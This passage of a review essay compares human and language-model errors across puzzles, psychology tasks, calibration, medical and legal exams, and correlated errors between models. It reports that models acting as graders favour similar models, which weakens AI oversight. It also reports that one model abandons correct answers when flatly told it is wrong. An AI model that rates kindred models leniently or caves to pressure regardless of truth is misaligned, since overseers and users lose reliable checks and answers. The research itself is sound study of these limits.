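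Three of the four configurations are the same model at different settings, so part of the higher range comes from comparing GPT-OSS-120B with itself. The format also differed, since people saw coloured cells while the models wrote their grids as rows of digits, and a symmetry that is obvious in colour may be hard to find in digits. Still, a ceiling effect is unlikely to explain these figures, because even the best configuration failed about a fifth of the time.

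Word puzzles give similar numbers. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) used 58 puzzles from the New York Times game Spelling Bee, in which players make words from seven letters. It compared models' results with the success rates of 10,000 players per puzzle, and agreement between human and model difficulty ranged from 0.28 to 0.42. The models usually missed some ordinary words that most players found, including "data" (found by about 91% of players, missed in 94% of model attempts) and "illicit" (found by 84%, missed in 98%).

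Those two figures may overstate the gap between models and players. Thirty of the 39 model configurations belonged to the Qwen3 family, whose largest member found fewer than a quarter of all valid words, so a high miss rate was normal. The players may also have used the game's hints. But the pattern remains among the other nine configurations, which were versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini. Even if those nine accounted for every success on "illicit", they would have missed it more than 90% of the time, while GPT-5-mini at its best found 68% of all words. Tuck and Verma suggest that the models avoid unusual letter patterns such as doubled consonants, but they have not tested this hypothesis.

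By contrast, a Dutch study found that models were more often right on puzzles that more people had solved. In *The Shared Word*, van Noord and Voors (2026) wrote puzzles with three clues to one word. For example, a football coach, a drink similar to eggnog and a legal profession all lead to *advocaat*. Three native speakers attempted each of 200 puzzles.

| People who solved the puzzle | Puzzles | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) |
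|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 43 | 21.3% | 31.4% | 72.5% |
| 1 of 3 | 47 | 33.3% | 50.0% | 90.4% |
| 2 of 3 | 53 | 41.5% | 68.6% | 93.4% |
| 3 of 3 | 57 | 55.8% | 78.9% | 95.3% |

Word frequency is a plausible reason for the agreement. Both people and models did better when the answer was a common word, with correlations of 0.34 and 0.45 between word frequency and success. Both learn words through exposure, so they find rare words harder. However, three human answers per puzzle are too few to identify puzzles that people almost never miss.

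People and models also make some of the same errors on easy questions about everyday situations. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 models short scenarios. In one, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader is asked whether the soup gets warmer or colder. It gets colder, because it is not on the stove, but many people and models choose "warmer". People were right 71% of the time overall. In a second group of 70, people tended to make the same error when they saw a question again, so carelessness is not the whole explanation.

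Gemma 4 12B matched people best. Its accuracy correlated with theirs at 0.89 across 11 types of scenario, each asked in two ways, but the match on individual questions was only moderate. It was also less accurate than people, scoring 61%. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored 90% and 87%, but they matched the human pattern less closely. A model that stops making the errors people make will tend to score lower on this measure of similarity.

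Problems that take people longer may also take models more work. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared the time people spent on problems that required inferring an explanation with the amount of text models generated before answering. The two were correlated after controlling for question length, most clearly for GPT-OSS-120B. LeGris and colleagues cite a similar result for the ARC puzzles, on which people's and models' success rates agree only weakly. Researchers dispute what such correlations mean. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that giving two GPT-OSS models a larger reasoning budget did not change how closely their effort matched that of people. Similar effort also doesn't imply similar success, since a person and a model can both put a lot of effort into a problem that only one of them solves.

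These results vary so much partly because researchers choose their questions in different ways. When Kelly and colleagues compared people with models on questions written to make models fail, the correlation across 19 categories was −0.64. Agreement on difficulty therefore depends on which questions, people and models are compared, and no single figure measures how human a model's errors are.

### What has changed since 2024

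*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, Nature, 2024) is an influential source for the claim that there is no range of easy tasks on which models are reliably correct. The researchers tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and rearranging information. They scored each task's difficulty from 0 to 100, according to the percentage of average people whom others would expect to fail it.

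Accuracy fell as tasks got harder for people, so models and people still broadly had difficulty with the same tasks. But models also failed on easy tasks, and no model in Meta's LLaMA family reached 60% on the simplest ones. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on tasks of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. A user who had watched a model add two 50-digit numbers would trust it with 3,913 + 92, but it might get that wrong. The one exception to this unreliability on easy tasks was GPT-4 on science questions, where it was almost perfect.

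Those models are now old, and one of the conclusions is out of date. Between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the error rate on the Dutch puzzles that all three people had solved fell by 78%, from 21.1% to 4.7%. It fell by about as much on the puzzles that one or two people had solved, and by 60% on those that nobody had. On that test, at least, newer models improved on the easy questions too. In Li and colleagues' medical results, models also made almost no errors on the easy questions. Newer models can't be the whole reason, because the 21 tested included GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Multiple-choice exam questions are also easier for language models than unscrambling letters.

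Strong models can still fail easy tasks that fall outside familiar formats. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), a team that included Google DeepMind researchers altered well-known mathematical and logical puzzles to make them trivial. Models did not necessarily do better on the easier versions. Those models date from mid-2025, but Kelly and colleagues found that models from late 2026 also failed some simple questions. Models now fail fewer easy tasks, which is good for users, but the remaining failures are harder for testers to find.

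### Rebuilding a wrong answer as a program

LeGris and colleagues tried to reconstruct the rule behind each wrong answer to an ARC puzzle, because a list of failed questions doesn't show whether a model made the same kind of mistake a person would.

1. They collected wrong grids from over 1,700 people and from the four model configurations. They discarded answers that probably reflected a misclick or no real attempt, such as blank grids, copies of the input and, on all but the smallest grids, answers with only one or two wrong cells.
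2. For each puzzle they took a short program that applies the correct rule. The programs use a small language of 160 operations, such as rotating a grid, recolouring a shape or selecting the largest object.
3. They showed a language model, Google's Gemini, the correct program and one wrong grid, and asked it to change a few lines so that the program would produce that grid. It made 15 attempts for each error.
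4. A computer ran every altered program. LeGris and colleagues kept those that reproduced the wrong answer, with a tolerance of two cells on larger grids.

Each surviving program is a hypothesis about what the solver did. In one puzzle, the correct rule is to colour every shape blue except the least common one, which becomes red. People who gave the most common wrong answer coloured the rightmost shape red instead. A small change to the program reproduces that answer, and the altered rule fits the first two examples but not the third. These solvers had apparently stopped checking once they found a rule that worked for the earlier examples.

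The method reconstructed 49% of people's wrong attempts and between 52% and 63% of each configuration's. People and models shared several habits.

People and models both oversimplified. On the puzzles with hand-written correct programs, the programs behind people's errors were 19.1% shorter than the correct ones. Changing lines tends to shorten a program anyway, so LeGris and colleagues repeated the procedure with correct answers. Those programs were 5.2% shorter, which leaves about 14 percentage points attributable to the errors. The programs behind the models' errors were also shorter than comparable programs for correct answers, by 11.9% for Qwen3.5-27B and up to 29.3% for GPT-OSS-120B at low effort.

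People and models also both settled for rules that fitted only some of the examples. Such rules accounted for 20.9% of people's reconstructed errors and 20% to 40% of the models'. The most common error for both was to pick the right operation but tie it to the wrong feature, as with the rightmost shape. This made up 45% of people's errors and 43% to 64% of the models'.

LeGris and colleagues then trained classifiers to tell human errors from machine errors. The classifiers' only input was how many times each of the 160 operations had been added or removed in each error. The score is the chance that a classifier rates a machine error as more machine-like than a human error on the same puzzle, and random guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.77 for GPT-OSS-120B at medium and low effort, which solved fewer puzzles than people. For Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B at high effort,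 which solved more puzzles than people, scores were 0.57 to 0.63, which is not reliably better than chance.

The experiment doesn't establish that models' errors become more human as models improve. The stronger configurations made fewer errors, so their classifiers had only 197 and 236 machine errors to learn from, against 714 and 991 for the weaker ones. LeGris and colleagues warn against attributing the difference to accuracy alone. A classifier that counts operations also misses a lot of information, such as which shape was recoloured. Some differences were still visible, such as in arithmetic operations, which appeared in 10–16% of the models' errors but only about 5% of people's.

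The selection of errors matters even more. About half of the stronger configurations' errors could not be reconstructed, and these probably include the most bizarre answers. The analysis also excluded more than a third of GPT-OSS-120B's failures at high effort, which contained no valid grid because the model ran out of space or gave an unreadable answer. Finally, the comparison used only the 56 puzzles on which people and all four configurations had made at least one reconstructed error, so it left out any puzzle that every person solved and a model failed. The finding is good evidence that models' errors resemble people's, but only on puzzles where both fail.

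The Dutch puzzles offer a rougher check, because van Noord and Voors sorted wrong answers by hand. Of the 28 answers from GPT-5.6 Sol that they first marked wrong, 16 were near misses that fitted one or two of the three clues. The best of the people who attempted all 200 puzzles made the same sort of near miss in 31 of 79 wrong answers. That person left 47 answers blank because nothing seemed good enough, whereas Sol left seven blank because it reached its length limit. A much weaker Dutch model, Fietje 2, made a mistake that neither Sol nor the person made, repeating part of a clue in 41 of its 188 wrong answers.

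### Similar averages, different errors

Psychologists often study the mind through effects, which are differences in performance between two conditions. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that show the same effects as people also err in the same way, by adapting 13 classic psychology experiments to text and giving them to 54 open models.

In the 2-back task, the subject sees a series of letters and has to respond whenever the current letter matches the one two places earlier. Both people and the models are more likely to respond wrongly to a lure, a letter that appeared recently but not two places earlier, than to other letters. Comparing only this effect would miss a large difference in error rates. The models responded wrongly to 33% of the letters that were not lures, compared with 7% for people, even though the earlier letters remained visible in the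 prompt and the models did not need to remember them.

In the Stroop task, the subject names the colour a word appears in, which may differ from the colour the word names. In the text version, a label states the colour the word appears in. Conflict between the two colours reduced people's accuracy from 97.6% to 92.5% and the models' from 92.6% to 55.5%. In conflicting cases, the models answered with the word itself 37.6% of the time, and people did so 4.2% of the time.

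A simple memory test produced the clearest reversal of difficulty. Models repeated nine digits in order 75% of the time, compared with 33% for people. They repeated three digits backwards 61% of the time, compared with 96% for people. An examiner who set only the nine-digit task, assuming the three-digit one was too easy, would have passed models that could not repeat three digits backwards.

Most of these models are small, and all but three answered without reasoning first, so the rates are weak evidence about the best systems of 2026. Larger models already did better on some tasks. Among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the excess Stroop interference was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero, though the excess of false responses in the 2-back task remained. The human figures come from the original experiments, in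 which people worked against the clock, and nobody gave people the text versions. Hou and colleagues' main point is about method, so these limits don't undermine it. People and models can show the same effect while making very different errors, so a comparison has to include the conditions in which people hardly ever go wrong.

### Human-looking mistakes on questions no human would miss

Models can resemble people in how they fail but not in which questions they fail on, because the two have different causes. LeGris and colleagues explain how solvers fail by satisficing, or accepting the first solution that seems good enough. People do this when the correct rule is hard to find or check. GPT-OSS-120B behaved similarly when it had less room to reason, and its errors corresponded to simpler rules that fitted fewer examples. Any solver with limited resources is likely to take such shortcuts,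 so the resulting mistakes look alike.

The tasks that are hard for people differ greatly from those that are hard for language models, so the two need shortcuts in different places. People recognise shapes at a glance but struggle to hold nine digits in memory. A language model can copy nine digits from its prompt but may have trouble reversing three. A model can therefore use a familiar shortcut on a question where no person would need one.

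The Stroop results fit this description. Reading the word instead of naming the colour is the classic human error, and a psychologist would not find the wrong answer odd, but the models made it nine times as often as people. GPT-5.4's diagnoses of a missing X-ray are similar. A hurried physician with an X-ray on the screen might well rely too heavily on a patient's age and race and suggest sarcoidosis, and a supervisor would recognise that mistake, but GPT-5.4 made it with no X-ray to look at.

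This limits what an examiner can learn from either comparison. Even if a model and people largely find the same questions hard, the model may still fail absurdly on a few questions among hundreds of ordinary results. If its wrong answers closely resemble people's, colleagues may recognise its mistakes when they see them, but the resemblance gives no reason to expect those mistakes only on hard cases.

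## Whether the errors can be foreseen, and whether copies share them

If difficulty is a poor guide to where a model will fail, a supervisor needs some other warning. The model's output may indicate low confidence, or people who have watched it work may learn where it tends to fail. If neither warning is available, the supervisor can get a second opinion, but that helps only if the second reviewer makes different errors.

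### Whether a model signals its own errors

A model's stated confidence can be useful in two ways. Calibration means that confidence matches the success rate, so that nine in ten of the answers given with 90% confidence are right. Discrimination means that right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. A model that is right on 90% of cases and reports 90% every time is perfectly calibrated, but a supervisor can't use that number to choose which cases to check. A model that reports 99% for every right answer and 98% for every wrong one is badly calibrated, but its errors would be easy to find.

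The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The Brier score is sensitive to both properties. If p is the stated probability of being right and o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then over n answers

Brier score = (1/n) Σ(p − o)²,

and lower is better.

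*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was poorly calibrated. On questions with buried evidence, the model gave 118 answers with confidence of 90% or more. Its average confidence in these was 98.4%, but 22 were wrong. Another five answers had confidence between 60% and 89%, and four were wrong. A supervisor who rechecked only those five would have found four errors and missed 22. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 spread its confidence more widely, and on the same questions it was only mildly overconfident.

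*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra picked 100 open conjectures in research mathematics that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling, and estimated its chance on each. It then attempted the 87 that remained after an audit. Its estimates had an AUROC of 0.714, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, especially since the model had already left out problems it gave itself less than an even chance of settling. The older, weaker models that Li and colleagues tested on exam questions barely beat chance at predicting their own mistakes.

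The results in medicine are worse. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven AI systems 32 real patient cases, nearly all with X-rays or other images, and physicians graded the answers. The systems failed 177 of 224 attempts. None of the 177 failed answers included a statement of uncertainty, a request for better images or a refusal to answer. DeepSeek Vision reported a missing CT scan in one of them, but the testers had attached it. The cases were deliberately hard, so the failure rate doesn't apply to ordinary patients. No physicians attempted the cases, so we don't know how often a person would have hesitated.

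A fluent answer can be wrong, so a model still needs to say when it is unsure. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models without internet access. On free-text questions, no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness, and correctness was negatively correlated (−0.46) with the answers' relevance to the question. Only about half the legal provisions the models cited were correct. The others were the wrong provision or did not exist.

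Few calibration figures exist for humans. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared models with one human tester on multiple-choice questions, and two models had better Brier scores than the tester. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.103 (lower is better) and tended to be underconfident, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Newer models were not always better calibrated. One tester is not a professional baseline, and people are often overconfident too. The premise that professionals give warning before they fail therefore rests mostly on everyday experience, and some models may already do this as well as professionals on some tasks.

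A supervisor could also ask "Are you sure?", because a person who was guessing will often back down. *Certainty robustness* (2026) tested several models with such challenges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally stated higher confidence when it was right, but it was extremely susceptible to being told flatly that it was wrong. If a model backs down whether or not it was right, the supervisor learns little from seeing it do so.

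### What people infer from watching a model

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people generalise from one answer to the next. They asked participants how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 tasks.

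For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, the changes were predictable. A wrong answer about chemistry lowered their expectations about metabolism, but a right answer about a television sitcom didn't raise their expectations about arithmetic. Wrong answers also changed people's estimates more than right ones did. Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model on these judgments to predict people's beliefs, then compared the predictions with the actual answers of eight models.

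Their score depends on how costly errors are. Let b be a person's belief that the model will answer correctly, and let y be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Each answer earns

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where a higher α gives more weight to wrong answers. A user with α = 1 relies on the model when at least 50% sure of it, and a user with α = 99 when at least 99% sure. At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight, 0.569. At 99% it had the worst, 0.379, while the much weaker Alpaca 7B had the best, 0.392.

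Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can induce false confidence, but the gap of 0.013 is small and is based on predicted beliefs about models that are now old. The scores themselves are more informative than the gap. At the 99% threshold, nearly all the weight falls on questions the model got wrong, so a score near 0.38 means that people would have given the model about a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. This was true of both strong and weak models.

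A model can match or beat another on every question and still make more errors in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable calculus. Users trust the first only with arithmetic and the second with all of mathematics, so the second makes more errors.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested for "human projection", the assumption that what is hard for humans is hard for AI. On 414 school mathematics problems, ChatGPT 3.5 was right 82% of the time and people 67%, and ChatGPT's success was unrelated to how hard people found a problem. Participants still expected it to do worse on the problems that people find hard. Their expectations fell with difficulty about half as steeply as when they predicted another person's results (slopes of −0.32 and −0.65), so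 they allowed for the difference, but not enough. Participants also lowered their expectations more after ChatGPT failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one, as an examiner using the Rasch model would.

Experience did not fully correct this. In a second experiment, people were better at one type of problem (78% correct, against 66% for the AI) and the AI was better at the other (66% against 23%). Participants made 60 choices between a human and the AI, seeing the result each time, and then made one choice for each type, covering ten problems. The best policy was to choose the human for the first type and the AI for the second, which would give an average of 14.4 right answers out of 20, against 13.2 for using the AI for both. When the AI had a name and a typing effect, 34% of participants chose it for both types, compared with 15% when the same AI appeared as a neutral "black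 box".

Projection can also make people reject a useful system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents real mistakes by a parenting chatbot that was usually accurate. For example, a chatbot asked which brand of car seat to buy might explain where to install the seat, or it might recommend a baby food. Both answers are useless, but the second is stranger. Of the parents who saw the stranger kind of mistake, 39% chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the more reasonable kind. Yet a strange mistake can be safer, because parents won't use advice about baby food to choose a car seat.

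Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected a similar reaction in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* but mostly did not find it. In their preregistered experiment, 577 people watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of $0.50 for each success.

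| Error rate seen | Average bid | Success rate that would justify the bid |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.27 | 54% |
| 30% | $0.24 | 48% |
| 50% | $0.21 | 42% |

The last column is the bid divided by the reward. The success rate that participants saw fell by 40 percentage points from the top row to the bottom, but their bids fell as if it had dropped by only 12. Participants may have been cautious in the top row partly because they disliked risk or doubted their ability to write prompts for the tool. Those who saw failures on easy diagrams bid $0.23 on average and those who saw failures on hard ones bid $0.25, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, failures on easy diagrams lowered people's stated expectations of AI slightly more than failures on hard ones did.

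Anthis and colleagues suggest that clarity may matter more than likeness to humans. A calculator is nothing like a person, but people rely on it because they know exactly what it can do. The tool failed only on the simplest diagrams or only on the most complex, so participants could see the pattern. Anthis and colleagues have not yet tested patterns that are harder to spot, such as when a model handles "lesion" correctly but invents a diagnosis for "mole".

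### What this means for a job interview

A manager who interviews an AI system as if it were a person will tend to ask hard questions and generalise from the answers. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. A good answer on tax law will therefore raise the manager's confidence in the system's bookkeeping, even though nobody has tested it. One absurd answer may lead the manager to reject a system that would outperform the current staff on most of the job. A fluent conversation with a named assistant is also the kind of presentation that led more of Dreyfuss and Raux's participants to hand everything over to the AI.

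The manager would learn more by sampling the actual work, including easy tasks, and deciding separately for each kind of task. The sample has to be large, because ten correct answers out of ten rule out only error rates above about 26%, with 95% confidence, and only for that kind of task.

### The arithmetic of shared errors

Whether copies of a system share their errors matters even if the average error rate is the same. Suppose 1,000 clinicians each see a patient with the same symptoms, and each errs independently on 1% of cases. About ten patients will get a wrong diagnosis, and the number will almost never exceed 20. Now suppose that all 1,000 clinicians instead rely on one model that errs on the same 1% of cases everywhere. If these symptoms fall in that 1%, all 1,000 patients get a wrong diagnosis, and otherwise none do.

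The average is ten patients either way, but patients in the second group can't avoid the error by going to another hospital. With a second opinion, two independent clinicians would both be wrong on 0.01% of cases, while two copies of the model would both be wrong on close to 1%. The rate for copies may be slightly lower because runs vary. After one of GPT-5.4's mistaken sarcoidosis diagnoses, for example, a second run would repeat the error about three times in four.

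Most real pairs of readers fall between these extremes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If two readers have error rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both are wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

They gave 15 open models the same true and false claims and inferred each model's verdict from its internal activity. By one method, errors correlated at 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found average correlations of 0.38 and 0.46 on two sets of questions among 15 models from nine families. The table applies some of these correlations to two readers who are each wrong on 1% of cases.

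| Second reader | ρ | Both wrong | Share of the first reader's errors that the second avoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 0.01% | 99% |
| Model from another family | 0.26 | 0.27% | 73% |
| Model from the same family | 0.36 | 0.37% | 63% |
| Average pair in Chen's more correlated set | 0.46 | 0.47% | 53% |
| Copy with identical errors | 1 | 1% | 0% |

These rows are illustrations, because the correlations come from tasks with much higher error rates. They suggest that a second model is worth having, but that the two models would still make 27 to 47 times as many joint errors as they would if their errors were independent.

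Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing a model from another family made little difference in practice. With one method, pairs of models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, and pairs from different families both accepted 8.9%. With another method, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%. At such high error rates, about half of the joint error would occur even if the models were independent, so accuracy matters as much as diversity. Correlation matters more when errors are rare, and it accounts for 96% of the joint error in the second row of the table.

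### How far different models share errors

The correlation ρ measures how much two models tend to fail on the same questions, but not whether they give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often they do. On a leaderboard of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

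Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable, using a stricter measure. They adapted error consistency, κ, so that two different wrong answers no longer count as agreement. Their version replaces the observed agreement with the chance that the two models would pick the same option, given the probability each assigns to every option. Like κ, it corrects for accuracy.

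Some of this trend may come from faulty benchmarks. If the answer key is wrong, two good models will agree on the right answer and both be marked wrong. Many models and people will also make the same mistake on a question with one very tempting wrong option.

The similarity matters when one model checks another. Goel and colleagues had models grade free-text answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Across nine judges, models more similar to the judge got higher marks, even after adjustment for accuracy.

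Adding more models brings less than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models judge about 1,000 items. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, their votes are worth roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. With φ = 0.391, nine judges are worth 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independence would predict fewer than one.

Pairwise correlations also may not show how often all the models in a group fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of all questions, and any two are both wrong on a quarter, as expected if their errors were independent. All three could be wrong together on a quarter of the questions, or on none. Chen therefore counted joint failures directly in a pool of 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 missed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems,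 or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted that all 67 would miss 2.3%.

Models also share errors in professional domains. On the multiple-choice part of the Colombian law test, models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. In *ClinEdge*, all seven systems failed 11 of the 32 cases, compared with about six expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. On one hip X-ray, all seven missed the same second fracture. The overlap in *ClinEdge* was moderate, however, with pairs of systems both passing or both failing 74.4% of the time, against 66.8% expected by chance (κ of about 0.23).

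*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. These figures overstate how much the models have in common, because an unexpected event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. In clinical genetics, *CGBench* (2025) found that models tended to give different wrong answers, so comparing a model's answer with a second model's would often have revealed that something was wrong. But on one task, every model was wrong on 74.6% of the items, and for those items the comparison would not have revealed the correct answer.

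Shared errors can also lead every firm to reject the same applicants. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 firms, each interviewing the quarter of applicants ranked highest by a randomly chosen language model. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Not all of the difference is due to error, because some applicants are a poor fit and any competent recruiter would reject them.

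### A person as the second reader

Human professionals don't fail independently either. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a 1986 experiment in which researchers ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million tests each. The versions failed on the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are harder than others. For example, breast lesions that radiologists find difficult to diagnose are also difficult for AI. The 0.01% figure for two clinicians assumes independence, so it is a best case.

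A person is still likely to be a better check on a model than a second model is. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, 2025) gave physicians and language models the same 2,133 case descriptions. Amoei and colleagues reported that errors differed more between people and models than between one model and another.

That advantage can disappear once the clinician and the model work together. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which the model gave every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of sampled cases when it answered after the clinician, compared with 3% when it answered first. In another trial, incorrect advice from a model cut physicians' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points, even though the physicians had 20 hours of training in using AI. Amoei and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians record their own judgment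 before they see the model's.

They also propose that hospitals use their own cases to measure how often a model and a clinician are both wrong before adopting the model. In their worked example, the clinician is wrong on 9.5% of 1,000 cases, the model on 7.5%, and both on 1.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.71% of cases, so a correlation (ρ) of only 0.10 is enough to make joint errors about twice as common.

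### Finding an error once and fixing it everywhere

One large advantage of shared errors is that a developer who discovers a model's blind spot can correct it in every copy, whereas correcting one clinician's blind spot leaves a hospital's other clinicians with their own.

Suppose a model's error affects ten patients a day across all hospitals, and staff notice one such error in 50. On average, about 50 patients will suffer the error before the first report, and another 140 will if the repair takes two weeks. The error then stops, whereas scattered human errors at the same rate would continue year after year. But if the model's errors come without warning and look plausible, so that staff notice only one in 1,000, about 1,000 patients will suffer the error before anyone reports it.

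Some shared errors can be reduced without retraining the models. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, studied a blind spot common to 12 models from several companies. For example, when asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, models often recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. On 1,145 questions selected because a strong model had failed them, the best of the 12 avoided the error 54.8% of the time. Changes to the prompt closed much of the gap.

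A repair can also create new errors. For example, models trained to decline questions about missing images began to refuse some questions about images that were fine. An update reaches every copy at once, so a new error spreads as fast as the correction. Amoei and colleagues would therefore require a new audit after every material change of version. Such audits need many cases. Under the pass mark in their example, a clinician and a model with fully independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, because that sample is too small to rule out overlap. With 20,000 cases, they would pass 60%. A hospital whose supplier updates the model every few months might not finish one audit before the next version arrives.

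## How AI that passes professional exams fails at professional work

Hospitals and firms could run fewer audits of their own if exam results showed how well a model would do the job. Models do score high on medical licensing exams. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports four models' scores on 793 questions from Japan's 2019 and 2025 exams. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 97.2%, and Grok-4 lowest, at 95.6%, with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in between. Gemini answered 98.4% of the easy questions and 93.2% of the difficult ones correctly, roughly the pattern an examiner would expect. On US licensing questions, GPT-5 scored 94.6% in Li and colleagues' tests. All these models date from 2025, and their scores left later models little room to improve.

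The best-known result in law dates from 2023, when OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the exam for a licence to practise law, with a score around the top 10% of candidates. That ranking may have compared GPT-4 with people who had already failed the exam at least once, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Did OpenAI's GPT-4 really pass the bar exam?* GPT-4 also did worse than practising lawyers on the essays. The essays are closer to a lawyer's daily work, according to a researcher quoted in the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*.

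### The objection to giving models human exams

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* (AI Snake Oil, 2023) that exam results are very weak evidence of how well a model will handle a professional's real problems. Their first concern was contamination, where a model's training data includes the test questions or close copies of them. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. When they gave it easy problems from the programming contest site Codeforces, it regularly solved those from before 5 September 2021 but none from after 12 September.

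Their second objection applies even if every question is new to the model. Bar exam questions resemble each other more than they resemble a lawyer's work, so training on past exams can raise a model's score without making the model more useful. Bar exams also test subject knowledge more than practical skill, and language models are best at subject knowledge. In the terms of a validity argument, the score may generalise to other exam questions without extrapolating to the job.

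Contamination never fully explained the medical scores, because, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged, Microsoft and OpenAI had tested GPT-4 on medical questions behind a paywall. Their essay also called the idea that ChatGPT could replace professionals "far-fetched", but models have since come much closer to professional standards on many tasks. Their main claim can still be checked. If it is right, models with excellent exam scores will fail at work in ways the scores did not predict. Professionals with excellent scores fail in such ways too, so we also have to ask whether a competent professional would have made the same error.

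### Medical questions with the right answer removed

*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard set of multiple-choice medical questions, and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct for 68 of them. Six models, prompted to reason step by step, then answered both versions of those 68 questions.

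| Model | Correct, original | Correct, changed | Drop (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o | 85.3–92.6% | 48.5–61.8% | 26.5–36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

The paper's text and table differ on which of the three models in the third row had which result, but the range is clear. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that really reasoned through a case would do equally well on both versions, because the medicine is the same. They take the drop as a sign that the models relied partly on familiar answer patterns.

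The changed question is harder for anyone, though, because picking the best of the listed options is no longer enough. The candidate must be sure enough of an unlisted answer to reject a plausible listed one. Medical students would presumably lose marks too, but none took the test, so the human error rate that the definition requires is missing. DeepSeek-R1's drop of nine points may be no larger than theirs would be. A fall from 81% to 43% would be surprising in people who know the material, but only testing students could show whether their scores would fall that far.
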